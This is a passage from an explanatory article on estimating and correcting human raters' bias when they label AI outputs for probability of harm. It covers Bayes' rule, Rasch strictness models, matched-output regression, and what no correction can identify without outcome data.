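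For some purposes, the team doesn't need to know why Ana's and Ben's flags differ. It can use Bayes' rule to convert each rater's flags into a probability of harm, as in the last two rows of the table, which assume that 10% of outputs are harmful. An output that Ana flags has a 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25% chance of being harmful, and one that Ben flags has a 44% chance.

The correction assumes that Ana uses the same threshold for every output. If she lowers it for grave harms, the team needs separate hit and false alarm rates for grave and mild outputs, which requires a reference set about twice as large. Even then, a lower threshold for grave outputs would not show that she overestimates their probability.

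Experts can put together a reference set for a policy question, but a reference set for whether anyone got hurt needs data on outcomes, which the team lacked to begin with.

### Strictness models

Exam boards have a similar problem with examiners who mark harshly or generously. Peh and colleagues describe the usual solution, the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates the quality of the work and the strictness of the examiner together. (Its users call strictness "severity", which would be confusing here.) A version for harm labels could be:

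log odds of choosing a category over the one below it = *h* + *s* − *t*

Here *h* is how high the output belongs on the scale, *s* is the rater's strictness, and *t* is how hard it is to reach that category. Suppose a rater with *s* = 0 is equally likely to call an output "high" or "medium". A rater with *s* = 1 choosing between those two will pick "high" 73% of the time.

The model doesn't need an answer key, only enough outputs that several raters have judged. A team can therefore use it to compare raters or to notice that one has become stricter since last month, which Peh and colleagues warn can happen. The team could also estimate each rater's strictness separately for grave and mild outputs, which would show that severity affects Ana more than Ben.

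It would not show how much severity affects raters on average. Adding 1 to every rater's *s* and subtracting 1 from every output's *h* leaves every prediction unchanged. The software therefore has to fix the scale, usually by setting average strictness to zero, which makes the average rater unbiased by assumption.

### Regression on matched outputs

Matched outputs can supply what the strictness model lacks. In the earlier hay fever scenarios, for example, any average difference between the mild and grave versions must come from the raters. The team can fit this regression to the labels:

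label = rater's average + scenario's average + *b* × (1 if grave, 0 if mild) + error

The coefficient *b* is the severity effect. If the same regression were run on unmatched outputs, *b* would also reflect real differences in how likely grave and mild harms are. Grave harms are generally rarer, so *b* could be negative even if raters were raising their probability estimates because of severity.

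Suppose the mild versions average 13% and the grave ones 16%. The simplest correction is to subtract three points from every grave label, but that would turn a label of 2% into −1%. Subtracting in log odds avoids this. The difference between 13% and 16% is about 0.24 in log odds, and subtracting it turns 2% into 1.6% and 50% into 44%. Both corrections assume that the effect in the matched scenarios applies equally to other scenarios, which is doubtful if, as the theory predicts, raters shade more when they are less certain.

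Corrections after the fact have a mixed record. Zihlmann inferred people's beliefs from their reports and found that the inferred beliefs predicted real outcomes better than reports made under incentives. But Danz and colleagues tried to undo the pull towards the middle in one of their datasets and could not recover the pattern that appeared when people had not seen the payment details. In Offerman and Palley's model, everyone with a belief between 34% and 66% reports 50%, so their individual beliefs cannot be recovered from their reports with any formula.

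### What no correction can recover

Imagine a large set of labels that average 10% for mild outputs and 13% for grave ones. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | True chance, mild | True chance, grave | Raters add, mild | Raters add, grave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters shade grave outputs | 10% | 10% | 0 | 3 |
| Raters are accurate | 10% | 13% | 0 | 0 |
| Raters inflate everything, and grave outputs more | 5% | 5% | 5 | 8 |

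If all raters behave alike, the labels, the agreement between raters and their estimated strictness are the same in all three cases. In general, we can add any amount to the true chance of harm for grave outputs and subtract the same amount from the bias without changing a single label. If a statistical model seems to separate the true chance from the bias, the separation must come from one of the model's assumptions.

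Matched outputs can rule out the case where raters are accurate, because the experimenter has made the true chances of harm equal. The other two cases both produce a three-point gap, so the team can distinguish them only by knowing the actual rate of harm for at least some outputs.

Checking whether raters inflate the probability of harm requires following many users. To distinguish a true rate of 10% from one of 13% with 80% power, a team would have to learn what happened to about 840 users, including those who never complained. If the harm affects one user in 10,000 and raters inflate that rate by the same proportion, the team would have to follow about 950,000 users.
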